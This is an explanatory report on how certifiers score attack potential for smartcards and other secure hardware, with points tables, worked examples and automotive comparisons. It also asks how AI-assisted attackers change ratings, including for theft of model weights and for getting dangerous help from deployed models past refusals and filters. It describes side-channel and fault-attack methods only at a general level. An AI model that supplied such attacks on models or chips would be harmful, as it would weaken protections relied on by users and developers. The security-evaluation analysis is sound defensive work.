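# Rating attack potential for AI systems when attackers use AI

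## What attack potential means and why certifiers score it

Attack potential measures the effort that an attack on a product requires. Certifiers of smartcards and other IT products score it by adding points for five factors: the time the attack takes, the attackers' expertise, their knowledge of the product, their access to it, and their equipment. A product can earn a stronger certificate when the easiest successful attack on it takes more effort.

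Certifiers score the effort an attack takes because no product resists every attacker. A chip may be safe from a hobbyist with a laptop but still lose its secret keys to a team of specialists with a well-equipped laboratory and six months to work. Calling a product simply "secure" would be false in almost every case, and a bank couldn't tell from that label which attackers its cards will stop. A testing laboratory can check a claim about effort, and a buyer can compare that claim with the attackers they expect to face.

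### Common Criteria and the people who apply it

The rules come from Common Criteria, the international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) that laboratories use to evaluate the security of IT products and authorities use to certify them. Government agencies from twelve countries contributed to the 2022 version, including the US National Security Agency and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Common Criteria defines attack potential as a "measure of the effort needed to exploit a vulnerability" in the product. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 18045, sets out what evaluators must do. Its fourth edition was published in May 2026 (ISO, 2026). The 2022 edition, Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), has an annex that explains attack potential factor by factor.

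Every evaluation examines a product, or part of one, called the target of evaluation. The manufacturer, whom the standard calls the developer, describes the threats the target should withstand and chooses a level of resistance to claim. An accredited evaluation laboratory then attacks the target and proposes a rating for the attacks that work. The certification body reviews the laboratory's work, settles disputes and issues the certificate.

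The Joint Interpretation Library's guidance for chips, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), shows most clearly how these parties arrive at a rating. The evaluators write down their reasons for each value they assign, so the developer can challenge them before certification. If the three parties cannot agree, the certification body decides. A rating is therefore an expert judgement that has been open to challenge, rather than a measurement. The European Union uses the same approach in its certification scheme, the EUCC. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024) for that scheme, and the version now in force dates from 16 December 2025.

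Buyers can easily read too much into a certificate. Common Criteria warns them that an evaluation is meaningful only for the security properties the laboratory examined and the methods it used. One large exclusion is the inherent quality of cryptographic algorithms. Evaluators check whether the developer implemented a cipher correctly, but their vulnerability analysis does not count attacks that rely on a mathematical weakness in the cipher itself.

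### The five levels of vulnerability analysis

The developer claims a level labeled AVA_VAN, after the standard's names for vulnerability assessment and vulnerability analysis, with a number from 1 to 5. Each level sets the attack potential that the target must resist. Each class of attack potential, from Basic to High, covers a range of point totals.

| Level | Attack potential the target must resist | How the laboratory looks for weaknesses | Least effort that a remaining weakness may require |
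|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Basic | Search of public information | Enhanced-Basic |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | Public search, plus an unstructured analysis that draws on experience of similar products | Enhanced-Basic |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic | Wider public search, including conference papers and theses, plus an analysis focused on areas of concern | Moderate |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | The same wider search, plus a methodical analysis of all the design evidence, planned in advance | High |
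| AVA_VAN.5 | High | As for AVA_VAN.4 | Beyond High |

An AVA_VAN level combines the strength of the assumed attacker with the thoroughness of the search for vulnerabilities. AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 assume the same attacker and differ only in how thoroughly the laboratory searches.

The last column means that a certified product can have weaknesses that its certifiers know about. Sweden's certification body explains this for one level, AVA_VAN.2, in FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*. An evaluation at that level gives assurance against attackers with Basic attack potential. Evaluators need to report a remaining weakness only if an attacker with Enhanced-Basic potential could exploit it, and they do not consider attacks that would take Moderate potential or more.

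One successful attack is enough to invalidate a claim of resistance. In an example from the Common Criteria methodology, a developer claims AVA_VAN.5 and a laboratory finds a working attack in the High class. The target has then shown resistance only to attackers of Moderate potential, and the vulnerability assessment fails. The rating depends on the attack that takes the least effort, however many harder ones exist. Several weaknesses that each look hard to exploit may also combine to give an attacker an easier route, and under the methodology a lower overall rating may then apply.

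### The five factors

*Elapsed time* is the total time attackers take to identify a possible weakness, develop a way to exploit it and sustain the attack until it succeeds. Evaluators estimate it using worst-case assumptions. The bands in the Common Criteria methodology range from less than a day to more than six months.

*Expertise* means general knowledge of the technology and of attack methods, as distinct from knowledge of the particular product. A layman has little or none. A proficient person knows the security behaviour of that type of product, and an expert also knows the underlying algorithms, protocols and hardware, and the techniques for defining new attacks. A further level, multiple experts, applies to attacks whose steps require experts in strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography. The smartcard guidance from the Joint Interpretation Library distinguishes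 proficient attackers from experts by what they can do. A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust its parameters as a user manual describes, while an expert can devise a new attack or get one working that researchers have only just published.

*Knowledge of the target* depends on how closely the developer guards the information the attack needs. Public information might come from the internet. Organisations share restricted information with each other under non-disclosure agreements, only particular teams at the developer have sensitive information, and only a few individuals have critical information.

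*Access*, which the methodology calls window of opportunity, covers how long the attackers need the target and how many samples of it they need, since some attacks on hardware destroy the sample. Access is easy if the attack takes less than a day and fewer than ten samples, and difficult if it takes at least a month or at least a hundred samples. If the window is too short, the attack fails however skilled the attackers are, as when a system's owner changes a key every week and the attack takes two weeks.

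*Equipment* ranges from standard through specialised to bespoke. Standard equipment includes simple attack scripts and anything else that attackers can readily download. Specialised equipment takes some effort to acquire, such as tools for measuring a chip's power consumption or hundreds of PCs linked across the internet. Equipment is bespoke if it is very expensive, if its makers control its distribution, or if it has to be specially produced. Software counts as equipment throughout, and "very sophisticated software" is the methodology's example of equipment that may have to be specially produced.

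These factors are not independent. Attackers with more expertise or better equipment often need less time, and the Common Criteria methodology expects evaluators to allow for such substitutions. Attackers with less expertise can normally do less with advanced equipment, but the methodology describes an exception that matters a good deal for AI, which is when other people create attack tools that take little expertise to use and distribute them freely.

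A worked example in the methodology shows how to estimate the effort needed to defeat a defence. Users of a computer terminal choose a code of four to six digits, with no digit repeated and no runs such as 7654. In the worst case the code has four digits, which leaves 5,026 possibilities, and an attacker guessing at random needs 2,513 attempts on average. The terminal locks for an hour at the sixth failed attempt but resets its count after five minutes, so an attacker can avoid the lock by making five guesses every five minutes, or sixty an hour. The average attack then takes about 42 hours. The limit on guessing lengthens the attack from minutes to days, but a layman could carry it out with easy access to the terminal, standard equipment and no inside knowledge. The methodology rates this effort below even the Basic class, because days of a layman's time add very little to the score.

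### Likelihood, motive and harm

Attack potential measures the effort an attack takes, not how likely the attack is, why anyone would mount it or how much damage it would do. The standard's wording is slightly unclear about motivation. *Model the System from Adversary Viewpoint* (Idrees, Roudier and Apvrille, 2014) quotes the 2009 edition's definition, which expresses effort in terms of the attacker's expertise, resources and motivation. The note to the 2022 definition still lists motivation, but it is not one of the five factors that evaluators score.

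The Common Criteria methodology explains why motivation is hard to score by distinguishing three things it can indicate. The first is the likelihood of an attack, but except at the two extremes nobody can derive a probability from motivation. The second is the value of what the attacker wants, which is subjective and depends largely on the owner. The third is the expertise and resources an attacker is willing to commit, but the rating already has separate factors for those. All three matter mostly before the laboratory starts work, when a developer decides whether to seek an evaluation and which level to claim. However, someone writing a protection profile, a set of requirements for a whole type of product, may know the setting well enough to put a figure on motivation.

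Idrees and his co-authors separate these matters in their model of attacks. One class covers the attacker's profile, including attack potential; another covers objectives such as financial gain or sabotage; and a third covers consequences such as disclosure or disruption. They also recommend assuming, as a precaution, that someone will carry out any attack that is possible and promises even a small benefit. Likelihood then no longer needs to be estimated, and effort is the natural thing to grade. This rule is reasonable for a laboratory but less helpful to someone dividing a security budget, because equally easy attacks on a cinema loyalty card and a national payment system get the same rating.

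### The same question about AI models

Certifiers are used to asking how much effort an attack would take, and the same question applies to two attacks on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. One is stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy of the model. The other is obtaining dangerous help from a deployed model despite the refusals, filters, monitoring and account controls its developer has put in place. A developer can't honestly promise complete resistance to either attack, so a useful answer would describe which attackers would fail and which would probably succeed. The research organisation RAND has already defined levels of protection against theft along these lines.

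An AI-assisted attacker is a person or group that uses AI tools for some or all of the work of an attack. Uplift is how much better a person performs a task with an AI tool than the same kind of person does without it. Attack potential is a rating of what an attack demands of whoever carries it out. Uplift can still affect the rating, because the rating depends on the least effort that would succeed. If a widely available tool lets a proficient person do in a week what used to take an expert a month, the least effort has fallen, including for attacks that laboratories have already rated.

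Attackers' use of AI matters to these ratings now because the five factors are calibrated to human work, and AI does a growing share of that work. Elapsed time means human working time, and the levels of expertise describe kinds of people. The Joint Interpretation Library also budgets laboratory testing in human labor, at about three man-months for a new chip at AVA_VAN.5. The factors don't prevent evaluators from taking AI into account, and the passage on freely distributed attack tools arguably supports doing so. The problem is the point values, which the Common Criteria methodology describes as "not mathematically proven" and says may need adjusting to the technology and its setting. The smartcard guidance rests on evaluators' experience and industry input. That experience is mostly of human attackers, and the values have no other basis if the attackers change. The latest revision of the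 standard does not appear to address this, since the main changes that ISO (2026) lists for Part 1 of Common Criteria concern terminology, conformance claims, the specification of modules and the correction of mistakes.

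## How the points are counted for smartcards

EU laboratories rate attacks on smartcards using version 2 of ENISA's attack-potential document, which closely follows the Joint Interpretation Library's guidance. The European Cybersecurity Certification Group endorsed the draft on 11 March 2025, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) made version 2 binding from 29 December 2025. Certifications that started before that date can keep using version 1.2, which ENISA has archived. Version 2 clarified who may see a chip's most closely guarded design information and added a reference to new rules for composite products, such as an application on a chip that already has its own certificate. Its revision history lists no change to the points.

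### Finding an attack and repeating it

Attackers usually need much more effort to work out an attack on a chip than to repeat it, so the smartcard rules score the two kinds of work separately. The identification phase covers creating the attack, building any test equipment, and showing that the attack succeeds on the product. It produces a script, which is a step-by-step description of the attack. The exploitation phase covers following that script to repeat the attack on another copy of the product.

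A partial result doesn't complete identification. If an experiment reveals only a few bytes of a secret key, the evaluators must establish how an attacker would get the rest, perhaps by taking more measurements or trying every remaining possibility. They don't have to run every experiment themselves, provided the attack clearly reaches something the product should protect and an attacker could realistically finish it.

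For exploitation, evaluators assume that a different attacker takes over with the script and all the background information. In a fault attack, for example, someone disturbs a chip at a chosen moment to make it miscalculate. The first attacker may have had to reverse engineer the chip to learn where and when to aim. The second attacker reads the position and timing in the script, so may need less time, less expertise and no inside knowledge. Laboratories often estimate the exploitation effort without carrying out this phase in full. The Joint Interpretation Library describes complete sharing of the script as the worst case, since criminals who attack for profit may not want to help their rivals.

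The points are split between two phases because people who rely on certificates, such as banks, need to know how much effort it takes to demonstrate an attack and how much it takes to use the attack once somebody has put a script on the internet. Evaluators still base the rating on the total, because the complete attack consists of both phases. An attack that is very hard to find but easy to repeat can therefore get the same rating as one that is easy to find but laborious to repeat. A bank that mainly fears widespread copying would learn more from the exploitation points alone than from the total.

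Some attacks earn points for identification but none for exploitation. If the first attacker extracts a master key that every copy of the product shares, the script will contain the key and nobody has to repeat the work. The five ordinary factors can contribute at most 32 points in the identification phase, so such an attack would need nearly the maximum on every factor to reach the 31 points required for the top rating.

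Evaluators also score the whole attack once, from preparation to success, however many steps it has. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), the companion document for products such as payment terminals and digital tachographs, explains that scoring each step and adding the results would count the same tools and expertise several times.

### The rating table

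For each factor, evaluators choose one level in each phase and take its points from the table. The table lists the points from the text endorsed in March 2025.

| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Less than one hour | 0 | 0 |
| Elapsed time | Less than one day | 1 | 3 |
| Elapsed time | Less than one week | 2 | 4 |
| Elapsed time | Less than one month | 3 | 6 |
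| Elapsed time | More than one month | 5 | 8 |
| Elapsed time | More than four months (extrapolated results only) | 6 | 10 |
| Elapsed time | Not practical | * | * |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| Expertise | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| Expertise | Multiple experts | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge | Public | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge | Restricted | 2 | 2 |
| Knowledge | Sensitive | 4 | 3 |
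| Knowledge | Critical | 6 | 5 |
| Knowledge | Critical+ | 9 | * |
| Knowledge | Not practical | * | * |
| Access | Fewer than 10 samples | 0 | 0 |
| Access | Fewer than 30 samples | 1 | 2 |
| Access | Fewer than 100 samples | 2 | 4 |
| Access | More than 100 samples | 3 | 6 |
| Access | Not practical | * | * |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
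| Equipment | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| Equipment | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| Special test samples | Public or not required | 0 | Not applicable |
| Special test samples | Restricted | 2 | Not applicable |
| Special test samples | Sensitive | 5 | Not applicable |
| Special test samples | Critical | 9 | Not applicable |
| Special test samples | Not practical (samples with known secrets only) | * | Not applicable |

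An asterisk means that the attack would be useless to an attacker. A single asterisk gives the product a High rating, whatever the other factors add up to. Without an asterisk, the total falls into one of five ranges.

| Attackers the product resists | Total points |
|---|---|
| No rating | 0–15 |
| Basic | 16–20 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 21–24 |
| Moderate | 25–30 |
| High | 31 and above |

The label in the left-hand column is the strongest class of attacker that the product resists. If the easiest attack on a chip scores 26, the chip resists attackers with Moderate potential, but an attacker with High potential could succeed.

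The points rise much more slowly than the effort. Cutting an attack from two months to four days lowers the score by 3 points in identification and 4 in exploitation. An attack that takes eight days gets the same points for time as one that takes three weeks, so a tool can save attackers a good deal of work without changing the score. Some rating ranges are narrow, though, and a product whose easiest attack scores 31 points drops to a lower rating if that attack loses one point.

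### Experts and proficient attackers

Under the smartcard rules, experts can innovate and adapt, while proficient attackers follow existing procedures. Adapting includes redesigning a known attack to work on a particular chip or get past a particular defence. Even an old, famous attack may therefore require an expert if it has to be redesigned for a new target.

A person can also reach either level through skill with equipment alone. Someone who can operate complex tools that a manual doesn't adequately explain counts as an expert, even if the attack is simple and well documented. The Joint Interpretation Library's example is a focused ion beam station, a machine that can cut and rewire the circuits inside a chip.

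Laboratories decide the borderline cases. They can require an expert for a fully documented procedure if it is very complex. They can also accept a proficient attacker for an undocumented procedure if it is simple and differs only slightly from a documented one. In each case they have to rate how difficult the attack would be for outsiders, who lack a laboratory's advantages, such as procedures from testing several similar chips.

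An AI tool may let a proficient person adapt a published attack to a new chip, which the definitions treat as expert work. An evaluator would then have to decide whether the attack still requires an expert. Changing the rating from expert to proficient would remove 3 points in identification and 2 in exploitation, taking a product from 31, the bottom of the High range, to 26. In ENISA's companion rules for hardware with security boxes, the same change would remove only 3 points across both phases.

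### Equipment and software

Evaluators classify equipment mainly by the market price of each instrument or workstation, new or refurbished, not by the cost of the attack. Equipment that costs up to €10,000 is standard, equipment between €10,000 and €200,000 is specialised, and anything more expensive is bespoke. Standard equipment includes personal computers, high-end graphics cards and fuzzing software, which feeds a program malformed inputs to expose errors. High-end oscilloscopes and laser workstations are specialised, and high-end electron microscopes and focused ion beam machines are bespoke.

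Besides price, evaluators consider whether the manufacturer restricts sales, whether attackers could rent the machine, and whether they would have to hire an operator with it. A bespoke machine that is easy to rent may move to a lower class. If an attack needs clearly different specialised test benches for different steps, its equipment counts as bespoke. If the benches are similar, as those for power measurements and fault attacks usually are, evaluators add a single point. Under the Joint Interpretation Library's guidance, an attack with bespoke equipment is expected to rate Moderate or above.

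Some attacks need complex analysis software that nobody sells, so the attackers have to write it during identification. Evaluators can score this software either as bespoke equipment or by the time and expertise that went into writing it, but they can't score it again in exploitation. If the attackers already have suitable software and only have to adapt it to the new chip, that effort counts in identification.

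AI tools complicate this choice. If an attacker can have an AI tool write the analysis software, the software takes less time and expertise to produce, which weakens the case for calling it bespoke. The AI tool would also count as equipment, since the definition covers software and online services. A cheap subscription that anyone can buy looks like standard equipment, which scores 1 point in identification and 2 in exploitation. However, the published list of example tools includes no AI assistant, so evaluators would have to rely on the general definitions.

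### Estimating time beyond the laboratory's three months

Evaluators are unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product, but an attacker may be willing to spend longer. At the end of their tests, the evaluators estimate how long the easiest successful attack would take an attacker. The score depends on this estimate, not on the hours the laboratory worked.

Evaluators can use the highest band, more than four months, only if they already have a working attack route and well-understood results that show how the time grows. Intuition or a lucky success isn't enough. Suppose a laboratory switches off some of a chip's defences and finds that its power consumption reveals information about the key. If theory relates the strength of the defences to the number of measurements an attacker needs, the evaluators can calculate how long the attack would take with the defences on. If the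 developer disputes a well-founded estimate, the laboratory runs extra tests. It has to inform the certification body, and these tests can't replace other attacks it had planned.

If an attack builds on one that the same laboratory developed for a similar chip, the rating also has to take the earlier time and expertise into account. The Joint Interpretation Library has no general formula for this, but the development effort no longer adds points once certification bodies agree that the attack is mature.

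Unlike the smartcard rules, the rules for hardware with security boxes convert the hours a machine works into human working time. In them, ENISA defines a day as 8 hours, a week as 40 and a month as 180. Evaluators normally count only labour, but they also count waiting time that the method itself imposes, such as during a long series of measurements or while glue hardens. If nobody has to be present, they divide the waiting time by three, because a computer can work 24 hours a day and a person works about eight. A measurement that runs unattended for 120 hours therefore counts as one working week. Of all the provisions in the two documents, this rule comes closest to covering AI agents that work through the night, although ENISA didn't write it for them.

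### Knowledge, samples and packaging

Points for knowledge depend on how secret the information is, not on its content. The detailed design of one chip may be classed as public if it relies on public source code, while the equivalent design of another is classed as critical. Giving the information to an authorised laboratory or certification body does not lower its class.

The smartcard rules split the general methodology's highest class of information into two classes, critical and critical+. Critical information is available to particular teams that strictly need it. Critical+ information is known to only a few individuals and should not normally leave the developer's premises, and in some cases only the developer's own tools can interpret it. If attackers needed either kind to find the attack, the points count under identification, because the script gives the second attacker the information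 they need. According to the Joint Interpretation Library, exploitation does not usually require sensitive or critical information.

For smartcards, the points for access depend mostly on how many samples the attack needs. An attack may need many samples even if it destroys none, because it succeeds on only some of them or combines data from several. Time with the product doesn't count toward access, since evaluators assume that attackers buy or otherwise obtain the chips and can study them for as long as they like.

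Packaging can add to the access score when the developer has included it in the target of evaluation. If simple etching or cutting removes the package, it adds no points. If removing it carries a relatively high risk of ruining the chip, it adds 1 point in identification and 2 in exploitation. The hardest packages, which take several experts and rare purpose-built tools to remove, add 2 points in identification and 4 in exploitation.

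### When an attack is "not practical"

Whether an attack is practical depends on the system around the chip. In one of the Joint Interpretation Library's examples, each card holds only its own keys, and the operator deactivates them within days of a report that the card is lost, so an attack that takes a week is useless. In another, the card holds keys for a whole system. An attacker could profit from those keys even after a year's work, because blocking that card would not make them worthless. The preferred approach is to decide case by case. Where evaluators need a general time limit, three to five years is a reasonable worst case, since operators normally replace a generation of cards within that period.

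The number of samples at which an attack stops being practical depends on *n*, the number of copies of the product the manufacturer will make. For identification, the limit is 2,000 samples or *n* / (1 + (log *n*)²), whichever is lower. For exploitation, it is 500 samples or *n* / (1 + (log *n*)³), whichever is lower. Logarithms are to base 10, and results are rounded down. With 20,000 copies, the limits are 1,025 samples for identification and 248 for exploitation. Above about 53,000 copies, the fixed limits of 2,000 and 500 apply, so the formulas affect only fairly small production runs.

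Because one asterisk is enough for a High rating, the threshold for "not practical" can matter more than any other step in the table. An attack that would take too long to be useful is rated High regardless of its other factors. If a faster tool makes the attack quick enough to be useful, the points are added up as usual. The rating could then fall by several classes at once, for example if the attack needs only a proficient person and standard equipment.

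### Special test samples

Laboratories sometimes test special versions of a product that attackers can't normally get. An open sample lets evaluators run their own test software or bypass some of the defences. A sample with known secrets lets them choose or know a key in advance, so they can quickly check whether an attack is recovering the right one. Both kinds save a lot of time. In a fault attack, for instance, an evaluator with an open sample can search the chip for weak spots without triggering the defences that would disable an ordinary product.

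This help could make an attack look easier than it is, so evaluators calculate the score twice. In one calculation, they estimate every factor for an attacker who has only the ordinary product. In the other, they use the effort the laboratory spent, or would have spent to finish the attack, and add points for the special samples. The number of points depends on how tightly the developer controls the samples: 0 if anyone can get them, 2 if they are available under a non-disclosure agreement, 5 if they are limited to a few organisations that strictly need them, and 9 if they never leave the developer.

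An attack's rating is the lower of its totals with and without special samples. If an attack would score 33 without them and 29 with them, its rating is 29, because a determined attacker might steal such a sample or persuade an insider to supply one. According to the Joint Interpretation Library, the two totals should be close, and further analysis is needed if they aren't.

Evaluators make an exception if the attack is not practical without the special samples, the samples are not publicly available, and the developer formally states that users cannot reach the function in question on products in the field. They then discard the calculation with special samples and count the attack as not practical.

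These rules apply to many attacks that use machine learning. In a supervised attack, the attackers train a model on measurements from a chip whose key they know, then apply it to a chip whose key they want. If the training is possible only with an open sample, the evaluators have to do both calculations. They also have to consider sibling products, which are already on sale and resemble the target but have fewer active defences or more available functions. An attacker could train the model on one of those instead. If a suitable sibling product is on public sale but its usefulness for the attack is not public knowledge, the samples count as restricted and add 2 points.

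### A worked example from 2015

Thiebeauld (2015), in *Who tells you that your secure product is actually secure?*, rated an attack that extracts a complete key for AES, a widely used cipher, from a secure element, a tamper-resistant chip that stores keys. The attackers measure a physical effect of the chip's calculations, such as its power consumption, and use statistics to work out which key best explains the measurements. Thiebeauld, the chief executive of the security company eShard, named no product, so the example is best read as a demonstration of the method.

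| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Less than one month: 3 | Less than one day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
| Access to the product | Fewer than 10 samples: 0 | Fewer than 10 samples: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Sum | 17 | 9 |

The first attacker is an expert who takes up to a month and needs critical information about the design. With the script, a proficient person can repeat the attack in less than a day without any protected information. Both attackers need only a few samples, but they also need specialised equipment. Time still scores 3 points in each phase, because the table gives more points for the same length of time in exploitation.

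The two sums add up to 26, which is Thiebeauld's total. He compares this with a requirement of 31, so the product falls 5 points short. His values all match version 2 of the smartcard rules, under which a total of 26 means resistance to attackers with Moderate potential. A developer who had claimed the highest level, AVA_VAN.5, would not get the certificate.

Time and expertise, the two factors that AI tools seem most likely to reduce, account for 13 of the 26 points. Critical design information makes the largest single contribution, 6 points. An AI tool would lower that part of the score only if it let attackers do without the information, for example by helping them reverse engineer the chip.

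### The general methodology's single scale

The general methodology of Common Criteria (2022) has no separate exploitation phase, so each factor gets one value for the whole attack. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) lists the general methodology's points alongside those for smartcards. O'Donoghue chairs a group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry association for secure devices. The highest points available for each factor, excluding asterisks, packaging and special samples, are as follows.

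| Factor | General methodology | Smartcards, identification | Smartcards, exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 19 | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Access, or window of opportunity | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Sum | 57 | 32 | 35 |

Time makes up a third of the maximum points in the general methodology, but just under a quarter of the 67 points available for smartcards. Expertise rises from about 14% to about 19%. A tool that mainly saves time would therefore tend to matter less for smartcards than on the general scale, and one that replaces expert skill would tend to matter more. These shares are only a rough guide, since few real attacks reach the maximum on any factor.

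The same total means different things under the smartcard rules and the general methodology, because the smartcard rules replace both the points and the ranges. Laboratories that apply the general methodology may not calculate a total for every weakness. At AVA_VAN.4, Common Criteria suggests that evaluators need to calculate one only when they doubt whether an attacker with less than High potential could exploit the weakness.

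## How ratings are agreed and how they go out of date

The certification body decides the final smartcard rating, but two competent laboratories could propose different values because words such as "expert" and "specialised" leave room for judgement. The industry has tried to reduce such differences by having an expert group maintain a shared catalogue of attacks and a set of agreed examples.

### The expert group and its catalogue

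The group began as the International Security Certification Initiative, an informal meeting of chip and card makers, software developers, evaluation laboratories, certification bodies and service providers. It now works under the Joint Interpretation Library as the JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup, or JHAS. *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards*, an early set of slides by Merle on the group's behalf, gives the group's main aim as making results comparable between laboratories and countries. Merle was technical manager of the evaluation laboratory at CEA-LETI, a French research institute. The group includes both developers and the laboratories that test their products. The developers know a great deal about attacks on their own chips, but they also have a commercial interest in how those attacks are scored.

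The group has changed the points table as its members gained experience. Merle's slides compare two early versions. The later one added levels for multiple experts and for multiple kinds of bespoke equipment, as well as the factor for special test samples. It also dropped a three-month ceiling on the longest time band, because the band should reflect the attacker's time, not the evaluator's. The points for the most tightly controlled test samples have since risen from 6 to 9. The threshold for resisting attackers with High potential is still 31 points, as in those slides.

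The catalogue covers physical attacks on the chip, ways around its sensors, fault attacks, side-channel attacks, misuse of test functions, attacks on random number generators, software attacks, and attacks across the boundary between applications on one card. Evaluators must consider at least these attacks for every target of evaluation, but they don't have to carry them all out. The laboratory chooses the relevant ones in agreement with the certification body. The Joint Interpretation Library also encourages laboratories and manufacturers to look for new attacks.

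The public version contains only outlines. Certification bodies hold the detailed descriptions and the example ratings that laboratories use for reference. An obvious reason to keep these private is that a detailed example would come close to being a set of instructions. But without access to the examples, outsiders can't check whether the group has changed its view of how hard a given attack is, or whether evaluators have already lowered a rating because of AI tools.

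### Why a rating can fall when the product hasn't changed

Attackers get better at attacking a chip after it is made. The smartcard rules allow for this partly through how they rate an attack: the effort of inventing it eventually stops counting towards the rating.

The time and expertise that went into inventing an attack count toward its rating, even when evaluators apply it to other products, until the date the attack is considered mature. The relevant certification body chooses that date, and the EU scheme then harmonises it. From that date, only the work of applying the attack to the product being evaluated counts.

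Suppose a laboratory spends three months developing a technique and four more days getting it to work on a particular chip. The time for identification scores 5 points before the attack is mature and 2 points afterwards. If the attack's total was 33, it is now 30, and the chip has dropped out of the High range even though the chip itself has not changed. The score for expertise may fall too. The rule includes no fixed test of maturity, so the date of the change depends on when certification bodies consider the question and agree.

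Evaluators make a similar judgement about analysis software that a laboratory has written for its own use. Such software can count as bespoke equipment as long as the laboratory considers it beyond the state of the art. If that is uncertain, the question may go to the European Cybersecurity Certification Group, the body of national authorities that endorses the rating documents.

Falling prices can also lower a rating. The Joint Interpretation Library says its equipment lists will need revision from time to time because computers become more powerful, tools become cheaper and easier to get, and new tools appear. If the price of a measuring instrument falls from €12,000 to €9,000, it moves from specialised to standard under the price guide. An attack that needs no equipment more advanced than this instrument then loses 2 points in each phase.

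Publishing a method has a less direct effect. A newly published attack still takes an expert to get working, so a research paper doesn't lower the required expertise from expert to proficient. That happens when somebody releases a procedure that others can follow with ordinary tools. A publication may also reveal protected design information, which then adds no points for knowledge because anyone can find it.

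### How machine learning entered the ratings

Evaluators have already had to account for one AI technique, the use of machine learning in side-channel attacks. In some of these attacks, attackers rely on experience to choose a model of how a chip's power consumption or radiation depends on its secrets. In a profiled attack, they instead build the model from measurements of a device whose secrets they already know. Template attacks use classical statistics to build it, but attackers can also use machine learning.

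JHAS put supervised machine learning and supervised deep learning under the same procedure in the smartcard rules as the older template attacks, with no extra factor or level of expertise for machine learning. The rules on special test samples and sibling products already cover the device that attackers train on. The computing power for training adds little to the score, because a high-end graphics card counts as standard equipment. A machine-learning attack therefore scores high mainly when the training device is hard to obtain, however sophisticated the model is.

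Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has written separate guidelines for evaluating resistance to side-channel attacks that use machine learning. According to BSI's *Side-Channel Resistance*, they belong to AIS 46, a collection of guidance for the German certification scheme that also contains guidelines for RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. BSI lists AIS 46 at version 3. BSI considered whether machine-learning methods beat classical ones in some respects, and whether combining the two would work better than either alone. It intends the machine-learning guidelines to serve as a basis for evaluations.

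BSI accepts that no implementation can be completely free of side channels. Designers can only reduce the observable effects until an attack needs such expensive equipment and so many measurements that it is practically impossible. A method that extracts more information from the same measurements weakens that protection, so evaluators have to know the strongest methods available, including machine learning, before they can judge a defence.

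This precedent is encouraging because the existing factors were enough, but it is narrow. Machine learning took over only the analysis of measurements, while people still prepared the chip, ran the instruments and decided what to try next. An AI agent could do several of those jobs at once, which would affect the time and expertise needed throughout the attack.

### How much publication matters: the automotive standard

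The clearest published figures on the effect of attackers' knowledge are for cars. ISO/SAE 21434, published in August 2021, is the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. Manufacturers who follow it list the ways someone could attack a component and rate the feasibility of each as high, medium, low or very low. A high rating means the attack is easy, which is the opposite of what it means for smartcards.

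The standard gives three example rating methods in an annex but doesn't prescribe any. One adds up points for the same five factors as Common Criteria. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) lists the values for this method as follows.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day: 0; up to 1 week: 1; up to 1 month: 4; up to 6 months: 17; more than 6 months: 19 |
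| Expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the component | Public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

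The other two example methods can't register attackers' progress on hardware at all. One looks only at where the attacker has to be, and rates every attack that needs physical access as very low. The other borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scale for the severity of vulnerabilities. It calculates exploitability as

*E* = 8.22 × *V* × *C* × *P* × *U*

where *V* stands for the attacker's position, *C* for the complexity of the attack, *P* for the privileges it requires and *U* for whether a user has to take part. Physical access sets *V* at 0.20, and the other three numbers multiply to at most 0.556. *E* therefore can't exceed 0.91, while anything up to 1.05 counts as very low. Under both methods, a key behind an open debugging port gets the same rating as a key in a specially hardened chip.

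Breier and Hou used the points method to rate four hardware attack steps against components without specific defences. They compared the first person to carry out each step with a follower who has the published procedure and the same equipment. They also varied the follower's access. An owner, or an analyst with a spare unit, has unlimited access. A workshop has the car for hours or days, and an unauthorised third party would have to remove and replace the part unnoticed.

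| Attack step | First attacker, unlimited access | Follower, unlimited access | Follower in a workshop | Follower, unauthorised third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading data through an open debugging or programming port | 4, high | 3, high | 7, high | 13, high |
| Voltage fault on an authorisation check | 14, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 18, medium |
| Power analysis of an unprotected cipher | 14, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 18, medium |
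| Electromagnetic fault on a boot or update check | 27, very low | 11, high | 15, medium | 21, low |

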